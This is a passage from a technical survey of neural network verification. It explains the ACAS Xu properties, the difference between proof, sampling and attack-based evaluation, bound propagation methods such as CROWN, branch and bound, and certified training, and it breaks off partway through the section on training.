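# Verifying machine learning models: the state of the art and what would count as a substantial improvement

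## What does it mean to verify a trained model?

Neural network verification is the study of whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. It grew out of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that software or hardware meets its specification. Engineers can read the source code of conventional software, but nobody can tell from a network's weights, often millions of numbers set by training, how it will respond to a new input. Developers therefore test networks on examples held back from training. Such a test covers only the examples in it, whereas a requirement like "never report clear of conflict when another aircraft is closing head-on" covers infinitely many situations.

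Engineers use "verify" for several activities that support different claims. It can mean proving that no input in a set fails, estimating from random samples how often inputs fail, or searching hard for a failing input and finding none. To distinguish these, we first need to define a network and a property.

### Networks and properties

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies a simple fixed function to the result, z. The most important such function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, adding the outputs of two ReLU units, one given x and the other −x, produces the absolute value of x. Verification treats the weights chosen in training as fixed, so questions about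 f have definite answers, even when nobody can find them.

A property pairs a condition P on a network's inputs with a condition Q on its outputs. The network f satisfies the property if P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x, in the notation of *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

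The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which raised worries about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks as its test case. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs (the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft). Its five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because each handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft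 lose vertical separation.

Property 3 of the benchmark requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. P defines this situation as a distance of 1,500–1,800 feet, an intruder bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite. It also sets minimum speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second. Q requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score.

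Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they tried it. Property 8 requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". Their program found an input on which the network did neither. The program ran out of time on property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers every angle and distances up to 60,760 feet. A verifier can therefore return "proved", "violated" (with the counterexample) or "unknown".

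A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case. A complete verifier with a time limit will still return "unknown" on hard tasks.

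Work on such proofs is fairly young. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 methods, only three of which predate 2017. Pulina and Tacchella published the earliest in 2010, and it could handle about 20 hidden units. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after changes too slight for a person to notice. Robustness to such changes became the field's most studied property. In 2017 Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 units. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters among that year's benchmarks,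 although some of its properties let only a single pixel vary.

For ACAS Xu the engineers could write down what a correct answer is. Nobody can write down, as conditions on pixel values, what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore ask an image classifier for something weaker that needs no such definition: images that differ very slightly from a correctly classified one should get the same answer. Let x be a test image, y its correct class and f_i(x) the score for class i, with the highest score winning this time. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single value. Local robustness at x, with perturbation radius ε, is then the property

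```
for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class i ≠ y:   f_y(x′) > f_i(x′)
```

A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 2/255 or 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 lets each of a photograph's 3,072 values change by up to two steps in either direction. That allows up to 5^3072 images around one photograph, a number with more than 2,100 digits, so it is impossible to run the network on all of them.

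*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, restates the property as a minimisation. The margin is the score for y minus the highest score for any other class. The classifier is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin within the radius is above zero. An attack tries particular images x′ within the radius, so any margin it finds is an upper bound on the smallest margin. A verifier computes a lower bound. If the attack finds a margin of zero or less, the property is false. If the verifier's lower bound is above zero, the property is true. If the attack has found only positive margins and the lower bound is negative, the question stays open.

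Whether a network is locally robust depends heavily on the point and the radius. Katz and colleagues also checked this for one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, they found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 but proved robustness at 0.025. At another, they proved robustness even at 0.1, but the proof took 14,560 seconds, compared with 6 seconds at 0.01.

### Proof, sampling and search

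A proof supports the claim that the network does not fail on any input in a given set, without assuming which inputs are likely or how capable an adversary is. It does assume that the verifier's implementation is sound and that the function in the proof matches the deployed network exactly, including the rounding in its arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. A single failure refutes the claim, but only if the input is in the set. Neither a proof nor a counterexample settles whether the property was the right one to require. For example, 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated property 2, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable.

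Sampling supports a different kind of claim, that at most a certain share of inputs fails, with a certain confidence. Suppose an engineer draws n inputs independently from some distribution and the network handles all of them correctly. A network with failure rate p passes such a test with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So with 95% confidence the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network handled that many independent encounters correctly, its failure rate would be below about two in a million with the same confidence. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, but it would not prove that no input fails.

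A statistical guarantee is weak in that it holds only for the distribution from which the inputs were sampled. The bound no longer applies if the inputs in operation follow a different distribution or an adversary picks them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by sampling, concedes that the reliability of such a result depends on how the sampling is done. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that sampling can miss rare events. One failure does not refute a statistical guarantee, because the guarantee allows for some. A fresh sample from the same distribution would refute it if it contained clearly more failures than the bound permits.

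Some methods combine a worst-case claim with a small chance of error. Li and colleagues call these methods probabilistic. Their claim covers every input within the radius, but they rely on random draws, so they may wrongly certify a non-robust image with a small preset probability, say 0.1%. That probability comes from the draws and does not depend on which inputs turn up later, so an adversary cannot raise it by choosing unusual inputs.

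Falsification, the search for counterexamples, can fail too, and a failed search directly shows only that we searched this hard and found no failure. For image classifiers, the standard searches are projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping it within the radius, and AutoAttack, a fixed battery of attacks. Concluding that the network is robust, as people tend to do, requires assuming that the search would have found a failure if one existed. A single success by any other search refutes that conclusion, though not the narrower claim about the original search. This is why *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) treats empirical robustness as specific to a given attack. Li and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have broken many purely empirical defences.

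If a search finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input and looking at the output. VNN-COMP relies on this when two tools disagree. The tool that reports a violation must provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

### Four accuracies

Researchers usually summarise an image classifier's performance as a share of test images, and four such shares need to be distinguished. Clean accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust at the stated radius. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that is locally robust at that radius, whether or not anyone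 has shown it.

Take 100 invented test images and a single radius:

| What happens to the image | Images |
|---|---|
| The network misclassifies it as it stands | 10 |
| The network is right, but an attack changes the answer | 22 |
| The attack fails, although a counterexample exists | 4 |
| The image is robust, but the verifier runs out of time | 6 |
| The image is robust and the verifier proves it | 58 |

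Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy 68%, true robust accuracy 64% and certified accuracy 58%. With other numbers, some of these could be equal, but their order would not change. Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, because a sound verifier certifies only robust images. No attack can change the network's answer on a robust image, so every robust image is among the 68 on which the attack failed. Those 68 are all among the 90 that the network classified correctly before the attack.

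The experimenter never sees the 64, only the 68 and the 58. She cannot tell which of the ten images in between are robust, because the attack failed on all of them and the verifier could not verify any. A stronger attack would lower the 68 towards 64 and a stronger verifier would raise the 58, without any change to the network.

In experiments, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be narrow or enormous. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be easy to verify. At a radius of 2/255, its clean accuracy was 79.21%, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39% and its certified accuracy was 65.08%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a 3.3-point range. The "teacher", a network whose outputs guided this classifier's training, was itself trained only against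 attacks. It had higher clean accuracy (88.67%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack (72.41%), but the paper puts its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but we can't tell from these numbers. Ten images are also thin evidence for "about zero", since a verifier that could prove robustness for a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about one time in eighteen.

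A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy but can be far lower, so choosing the model with the higher clean accuracy can mean choosing the less robust one. Melis and colleagues give an example with perturbations of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 78.95% on clean images and 42.48% under AutoAttack. They trained a second network with the same architecture to match the first one's outputs on clean images only, and it scored 81.32% on clean images and 0.52% under AutoAttack.

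A network can classify four in five test images correctly and still have a failure close to nearly every test image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues suggested a possible explanation, which is that the failing inputs may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test image. They said that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Whether or not this explanation is right, a larger test set drawn in the same way would mostly add more ordinary images, which would sharpen the estimate of average performance but leave the worst case within the radius unexamined. Similarly, a collision-avoidance network may give sensible advice at every sampled position and still give a wrong advisory between two samples.

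Certified accuracy also depends partly on the test set. Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one photograph. Such proofs exist for 65.08% of the test images, and we can use this figure to estimate the share among new photographs from the same source. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point. No proof covers a new photograph until somebody runs the verifier on it, and even then the proof shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right, because nobody has labelled the photograph yet.

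## How does a verifier prove a property of a network?

A verifier computes bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a set. If the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, it divides the set into smaller ones and bounds each. A network small enough to check by hand illustrates both steps. Its first layer comes from an example in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

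```
z1 = x1 + x2,   z2 = x1 − x2        (x1 and x2 anywhere in [−1, 1])
y  = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
```

The property to prove is y < 2.5. This is true because y never exceeds 2, but a verifier has to prove it without trying every input.

### A proof by hand

The crudest method uses intervals. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because interval arithmetic treats z1 and z2 as independent when both depend on x2. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to equal 2, which would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

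Linear bounds preserve the relationship between z1 and z2. For z between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 is never below ReLU(z) and touches it at both ends. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives y ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, because the x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at most 1, the bound falls to 3, which is still above 2.5.

The remaining error comes from the lines themselves, so the next step is to split on the signs of z1 and z2:

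- If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, only the first ReLU is active, so y = z1 ≤ 2.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y ≤ 2 and the property holds. Splitting on z1 alone would not have been enough, because with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 unsplit, the bound is z1 + z2/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. A split can double the work in one part of the search without any benefit there until a later split.

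### Bounding a whole network

Interval bound propagation treats every layer like the first step of the hand proof. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of each interval with a positive weight and the lower end of each interval with a negative weight. This takes little enough computation to do at every step of training, but the bounds get looser with each layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried replacing tighter bounds on some inner units with interval bounds. The bounds on the output shifted by up to 5.64 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six.

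Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared inputs, as the second step did. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It needs an interval [l, u] for the value z entering each ReLU. If l ≥ 0 the unit always passes z through, and if u ≤ 0 it always outputs 0, so either way it is linear and causes no error. A unit with l < 0 < u is "unstable", and CROWN encloses its ReLU between two lines:

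```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u·(z − l)/(u − l),      for some α between 0 and 1
```

To bound an output from above, CROWN starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's z values, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes these sums and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain, giving a bound of the form a·x + c. The largest value of this bound over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). In the example, a = (1, 0), c = 2, x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so the bound is 3.

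CROWN finds the bounds l and u for each inner unit by treating that unit as the output and running the same backward pass from it. Most of the computation goes into these bounds, because inner units usually far outnumber outputs. Zhang and colleagues still computed a certified bound for a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles curved functions such as tanh, which it bounds with chords and tangents.

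The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. The choice doesn't affect the proof of y < 2.5, but it matters for y > −0.5, which is true because ReLUs are never negative. With the same α for both units, the lower bound on y is α(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1, which can be as low as −2α. Setting α = ½ gives −1, which is too low to prove the property, while α = 0 gives 0, which is enough. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the lower line to be parallel to the upper one, which here means α = ½. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the slope separately for each unit, and certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

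Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead tuned all the slopes for each problem, using gradient steps to tighten the bound. This method is now called α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any point without making the proof unsound. The tuning can also tighten the intervals [l, u] of inner units, which makes the enclosures in later layers smaller. The method needs repeated passes through the network and a great deal of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound the stored slopes took up more memory than the network's weights.

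Other verifiers push sets forwards through the layers. A zonotope is the set of points that a linear formula produces as several independent variables each range over [−1, 1]. In the example, x1 and x2 are already such variables. A zonotope method writes each ReLU as z/2 + ½ + e/2, where e is a new variable between −1 and 1 that covers the approximation error. Adding the two ReLUs gives y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as CROWN's, and the set has gained one variable for each unstable unit.

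Star sets add linear constraints on the variables, so a verifier can cut a set exactly along the line z = 0. In the example, the cuts z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 divide the square of inputs into four triangles, and y is linear on each. A verifier can also use star sets to construct the complete set of violating inputs. Ladner and colleagues list this feature for the tool NNV. However, the number of pieces can double with every unstable unit, and finding the range of a star set requires linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The verifier nnenum therefore switches between coarse zonotopes and exact star sets as each subproblem requires.

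### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound repeats the last step of the hand proof as often as necessary. The verifier keeps a list of open cases. It bounds each one, discards those it has proved and splits the rest. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds a counterexample. The number of cases depends heavily on which units the verifier splits on, so verifiers estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose the best.

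A verifier can also split the inputs. In the example, dividing the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5 gives linear bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three pieces, which is another complete proof. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu with its five, but works poorly for networks that take a photograph with 3,072 values.

A verifier that splits on ReLUs but otherwise relies only on ordinary bound propagation is incomplete, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. In the earlier example, where the property is y > −0.5, y equals 2·x1 when z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. The property holds in this case because x1 is half the sum of z1 and z2, so it cannot be negative. But ordinary bound propagation does not use the conditions z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. It bounds 2·x1 over the whole input box, where the minimum is −2, so it cannot prove the property, and no ReLU is left to split. Xu and colleagues restored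 completeness by calling a linear programming solver, but only when methods that need less computation were not enough.

A later method, β-CROWN, builds the conditions into the bound itself. In this case z1 and z2 are non-negative, so subtracting multiples of them from y can only lower it:

```
y  ≥  2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2,      for any β1, β2 ≥ 0
```

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every input, which proves the property. β-CROWN tunes these multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. It adds one multiplier per split and avoids solving a linear program for every case.

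A verifier can make a ReLU linear by splitting its input range once at zero, but tanh and sine stay curved after any number of splits. GenBaB extends branch and bound to such functions by allowing splits at points other than zero. Each split narrows the interval, so the lines that bound the function fit it more closely. Because some error always remains, a proof may never finish if the property holds with no margin.

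### Exact encodings

Another approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a formula that combines logic and arithmetic has a solution. The formula consists of the network's equations, the input condition and the negation of the property, so in the example the solver searches for values with y ≥ 2.5. If no solution exists, the property is true.

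Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, starts with values that satisfy the linear equations but may violate some of the ReLU equations. For example, it could start with x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 = z2 = 1, both ReLU outputs at 1.25, and y = 2.5. Both outputs should be 1. Correcting one of them lowers y to 2.25, which violates y ≥ 2.5, so Reluplex has to change other values too. It keeps making such repairs, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has repaired that ReLU too many times. Its successor, Marabou, can also add up the violations of all the ReLU equations and search for values that bring the total to zero.

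NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for purely logical problems. If it shows that no violation can occur when units z1 and z2 are both active, it records the clause "not both active". When the search later makes z1 active, the clause forces z2 to be inactive without any new bound computation. The saving is small with two units, but in a large search, a clause learned in one part can rule out thousands of cases in others.

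Mixed-integer programming (MIP) turns each unstable ReLU into linear constraints with a switch, a, that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. With r as the ReLU's output:

```
r ≥ 0,    r ≥ z,    r ≤ u·a,    r ≤ z − l·(1 − a),    a ∈ {0, 1}
```

Setting a = 1 gives r ≤ z, which together with r ≥ z means r = z. Setting a = 0 gives r = 0. A solver can maximise y exactly by branching on the switches. If the solver instead lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper constraints meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives CROWN's upper line, r = u(z − l)/(u − l).

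Tighter values of l and u therefore also make the integer program easier to solve. Ladner and colleagues report that, for smaller networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN passes the intervals it has computed with α-CROWN to a MIP solver.

### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness by reducing from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", where p, q and r are each true or false. The task is to decide whether some assignment of these values makes every clause true.

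A short version of the reduction uses a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, the network computes 1 − ReLU(r − p − q), which never exceeds 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For each input x, the network also computes |2x − 1|, which takes two ReLUs and reaches 1 only if x is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of these terms over all m clauses and n variables, so it never exceeds m + n, and it can reach m + n exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that could always settle the property "output < m + n" quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

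Deciding whether a violation exists is also in NP, because linear programming can check a claimed violation in polynomial time, given a list of the units that are active in it.

This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not built to encode logic puzzles. In practice, the difficulty depends more on the number of unstable units. If there are k of them, they have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive states, and the verifier relies on its bounds to rule out many combinations at once. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable units, for which that maximum is at least 2^800, a number with 241 digits. A larger perturbation radius widens every interval [l, u], making more units unstable. This probably explains much of why one of Katz and colleagues' robustness proofs took so much longer at a larger radius.

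### What bounding one unit at a time cannot prove

The constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) So any method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region must allow everything the triangle allows. In the example, take x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so z1 = z2 = 1. The triangle allows each ReLU output to be as high as 1.5, so y can be 3. With the intervals at [−2, 2], such a method cannot prove an upper bound below 3, whatever slope or solver it uses.

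Salman and colleagues (2019) called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. They also showed, as Xu and colleagues report, that CROWN's slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program built from these triangles. If the intervals stay fixed, the best slopes therefore give the same bound as that program. α-CROWN can improve on that bound because it also tightens the intervals, but tightening would not help here, since z1 and z2 each range over all of [−2, 2].

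A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting or by treating units together. Since |z1| + |z2| is at most 2, the pair (z1, z2) always lies in a diamond that excludes the corners of the surrounding square. Over that diamond, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is at most 2, so a relaxation that handled the two units jointly could prove the property without any split. Choosing which units to combine is difficult because even 1,000 unstable units form almost half a million pairs.

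Cutting planes are a selective way to do this. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that rules out part of the relaxed problem without removing any genuine violation. GCP-CROWN attaches a multiplier to each cut, much as β-CROWN does for each split, so that bound propagation can use it. BICCOS derives cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. Once it has proved the case where both units are active, any violation must satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1, where a1 and a2 are the switches from the MIP encoding. The encoding also gives y ≤ 2·a1 + 2·a2, so y ≤ 2 in the remaining cases. One case and one cut therefore replace the three cases of the hand proof. The cut contains the same information as NeuralSAT's clause "not both active", but as an inequality it can also tighten bounds before the search has fixed either unit.

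Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on several sets of robustness problems. The table below shows results for three of those sets, all for image classifiers. Each entry gives the share of instances proved and the average time per proved instance. Clipping, in the fourth row, is Zhou and colleagues' own addition.

| Method | oval22 (30 instances) | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv |
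|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 66.7%, 29 s | 42.0%, 4.0 s | 47.0%, 8.3 s |
| GCP-CROWN with cuts from a MIP solver | 83.3%, 64 s | 47.5%, 10.5 s | 49.5%, 12.2 s |
| BICCOS | 83.3%, 32 s | 48.0%, 9.0 s | 51.0%, 10.8 s |
| BICCOS with clipping | 90.0%, 46 s | 48.0%, 7.5 s | 51.5%, 7.7 s |
| Upper bound on what is provable | 96.7% | 53.0% | 65.0% |

Adding cuts improved the results here by between 2.5 and 17 percentage points, but usually increased the time per proof. The average times somewhat overstate the slowdown, because proving harder instances as well raises a method's average. For CNN-B-Adv, the best result is still 13.5 points below the upper bound, so reasoning about several units at once has weakened the barrier but not removed it.

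### Why GPUs overtook general solvers

Until about 2020, branch and bound for networks mostly used linear programming to bound each case. Linear programs give tight bounds and show when a case is empty. But the usual algorithm, simplex, moves through a sequence of candidate solutions in which each step depends on the last, so it is hard to split across the thousands of small processors in a GPU.

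Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs are best suited to. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in a single pass. Looser bounds on each case are acceptable if the verifier gets through far more cases per second, and with tuned slopes and multipliers the bounds are often at least as tight. Xu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programming, but at most 3 times over the best complete verifiers at the time.

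Zhou and colleagues tightened the same kind of bounds with a GPU routine and with Gurobi, a general commercial solver, and timed both. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, even with a limit of ten simplex iterations, and the GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds. Their accuracy was nearly the same, with mean errors below 0.001 for both. α,β-CROWN still uses Gurobi on certain benchmarks, and NeuralSAT uses it for linear programs, but ten of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 ran on a machine with a GPU.

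Running a verifier on a GPU makes it faster but limits it to the GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any bounds. They split the weights across two GPUs and assembled each layer's weights only when the computation reached that layer. On networks with wide layers, this cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds, even in the last bit.

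### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues' clipping reuses information that earlier verifiers discarded. In the example, the linear bound y ≤ x1 + 2 proves the property only where x1 < 0.5. Any violation must lie in the rest of the box, so the verifier can shrink the box to x1 between 0.5 and 1. In the smaller box, z1 and z2 lie in [−0.5, 2] and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. This gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without splitting.

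Clip-and-Verify does this in two ways. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box, as above, and then updates the inner intervals using stored linear bounds. For one network, this update took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full pass. "Complete clipping" tightens the interval of each selected unit directly. Suppose the unit's lower bound is a·x + c and any remaining violation must satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. Then for every β ≥ 0, the minimum of (a + βg)·x + c + βh over the box is also a valid lower bound. As β grows, this minimum rises to a peak and then falls in straight segments, with corners at β = −aⱼ/gⱼ. Sorting the corners finds the peak exactly, without a general solver. In the example, β = 1 raises the lower bound on z1 from −2 to −0.5.

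Reducing the number of cases does not always save much time. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of cases, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. It produced no additional proofs on either benchmark. The strongest evidence for the method comes from harder control problems. For a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping. For a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished within the time limit, in about 29 hours.

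*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses the memory limit by cutting a network into consecutive pieces. If the first piece's outputs always lie in some set, and the second piece meets the property on everything in that set, then the whole network meets it. The paper's program, CoVeNN, defines the set by lower and upper bounds on each value at the cut. It starts with loose bounds, samples the first piece's outputs to see how much tighter the bounds might be, and uses an existing verifier to try to prove a guess in between. If the proof falls short by some amount, CoVeNN loosens the guessed bounds by exactly that amount, so the new bounds hold.

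The submitted version of the paper reports tests on 140 robustness properties of seven networks, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 of them and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11. CoVeNN proved 95 when it used NeuralSAT to verify the pieces and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN. On a network with 110 layers, neither verifier alone proved any of the 20 properties, while CoVeNN proved 13 with either. The comparison may slightly favour CoVeNN, because the researchers did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, and some of its optimisations did not support a layer type in three of the networks. The 110-layer network has only about 706,000 parameters, so the results show progress on deeper networks more than on larger ones.

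Cutting a network also loses information. Suppose CoVeNN cut the two-unit example after z1 and z2. The bounds at the cut would be [−2, 2] for both, and no refinement could tighten them because both values do span that whole range. In the second piece, y could then reach 4, as in the interval proof, and the property would remain unproved.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse clauses from earlier runs of the verifier on related problems. An engineer looking for the largest radius at which a classifier is robust, for example, runs the verifier on the same network many times, and each run normally starts from nothing. Clauses can be reused whenever the new problem is a refinement of the old one, meaning that its inputs and forbidden outputs lie within those of the old problem. The clause "not both active" from the example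 remains valid if the inputs shrink to [−0.9, 0.9] or the threshold rises to 2.6. It fails if the inputs grow to [−2, 2], where y = 2·x1 can reach 4. In a search for the largest safe radius, clauses therefore carry over from larger radii to smaller ones, but not from smaller to larger.

They added this to Marabou, with a logic solver that checks each new case against the stored clauses, and tested it on three tasks: finding the robust radius, verifying with repeated input splits, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the network's answer. The best speedup was 1.9 times, which is modest compared with the gains from GPUs, but the method works with any branch-and-bound verifier.

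## How can networks be trained or built so that proofs succeed?

The verifiers described so far take a finished network as given. Developers can also make the network itself easier to verify, and for image classifiers this has mattered more than any single improvement to the verifiers. They can train the network with a loss computed from the verifier's bounds, design it so that small changes to the input can change its outputs only slightly, or have it classify many noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer.

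### Why most networks resist proof

Proofs mostly fail even on networks that look robust, and not only on the ten images that Melis and colleagues tried. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attack, to build a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a radius of 2/255, the classifier withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, a second network withstood the attack on 41.62% of images, and the verifier proved robustness for none.

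Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to bound. Suppose the function is x itself, for x between −1 and 1. One network could pass x straight through, while a second could compute 2x and x in separate units and subtract. Interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output by −1 and 1 and the second's by −3 and 3. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such cancellation.

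The problem gets worse with width and depth. Melis and colleagues write each interval as a centre and a radius. The radius of a weighted sum is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In a layer with 256 inputs and random weights of +1/16 or −1/16, the values stay about the same size because positive and negative terms largely cancel. The radii can't cancel, so they grow 16-fold, and three such layers would multiply them by 4,096. ReLUs slow this growth because an inactive unit outputs exactly 0, and linear bounds recover some of the cancellation, but wider intervals still leave more units unstable.

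### Training on the bound

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. Certified training computes the loss from guaranteed bounds instead of from the scores. For an image x of class y, let mᵢ be a lower bound on the margin f_y(x′) − fᵢ(x′) for every x′ within the radius. The verified loss is the usual cross-entropy loss with these bounds in place of the margins:

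```
L_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),      summing over every class i ≠ y
```

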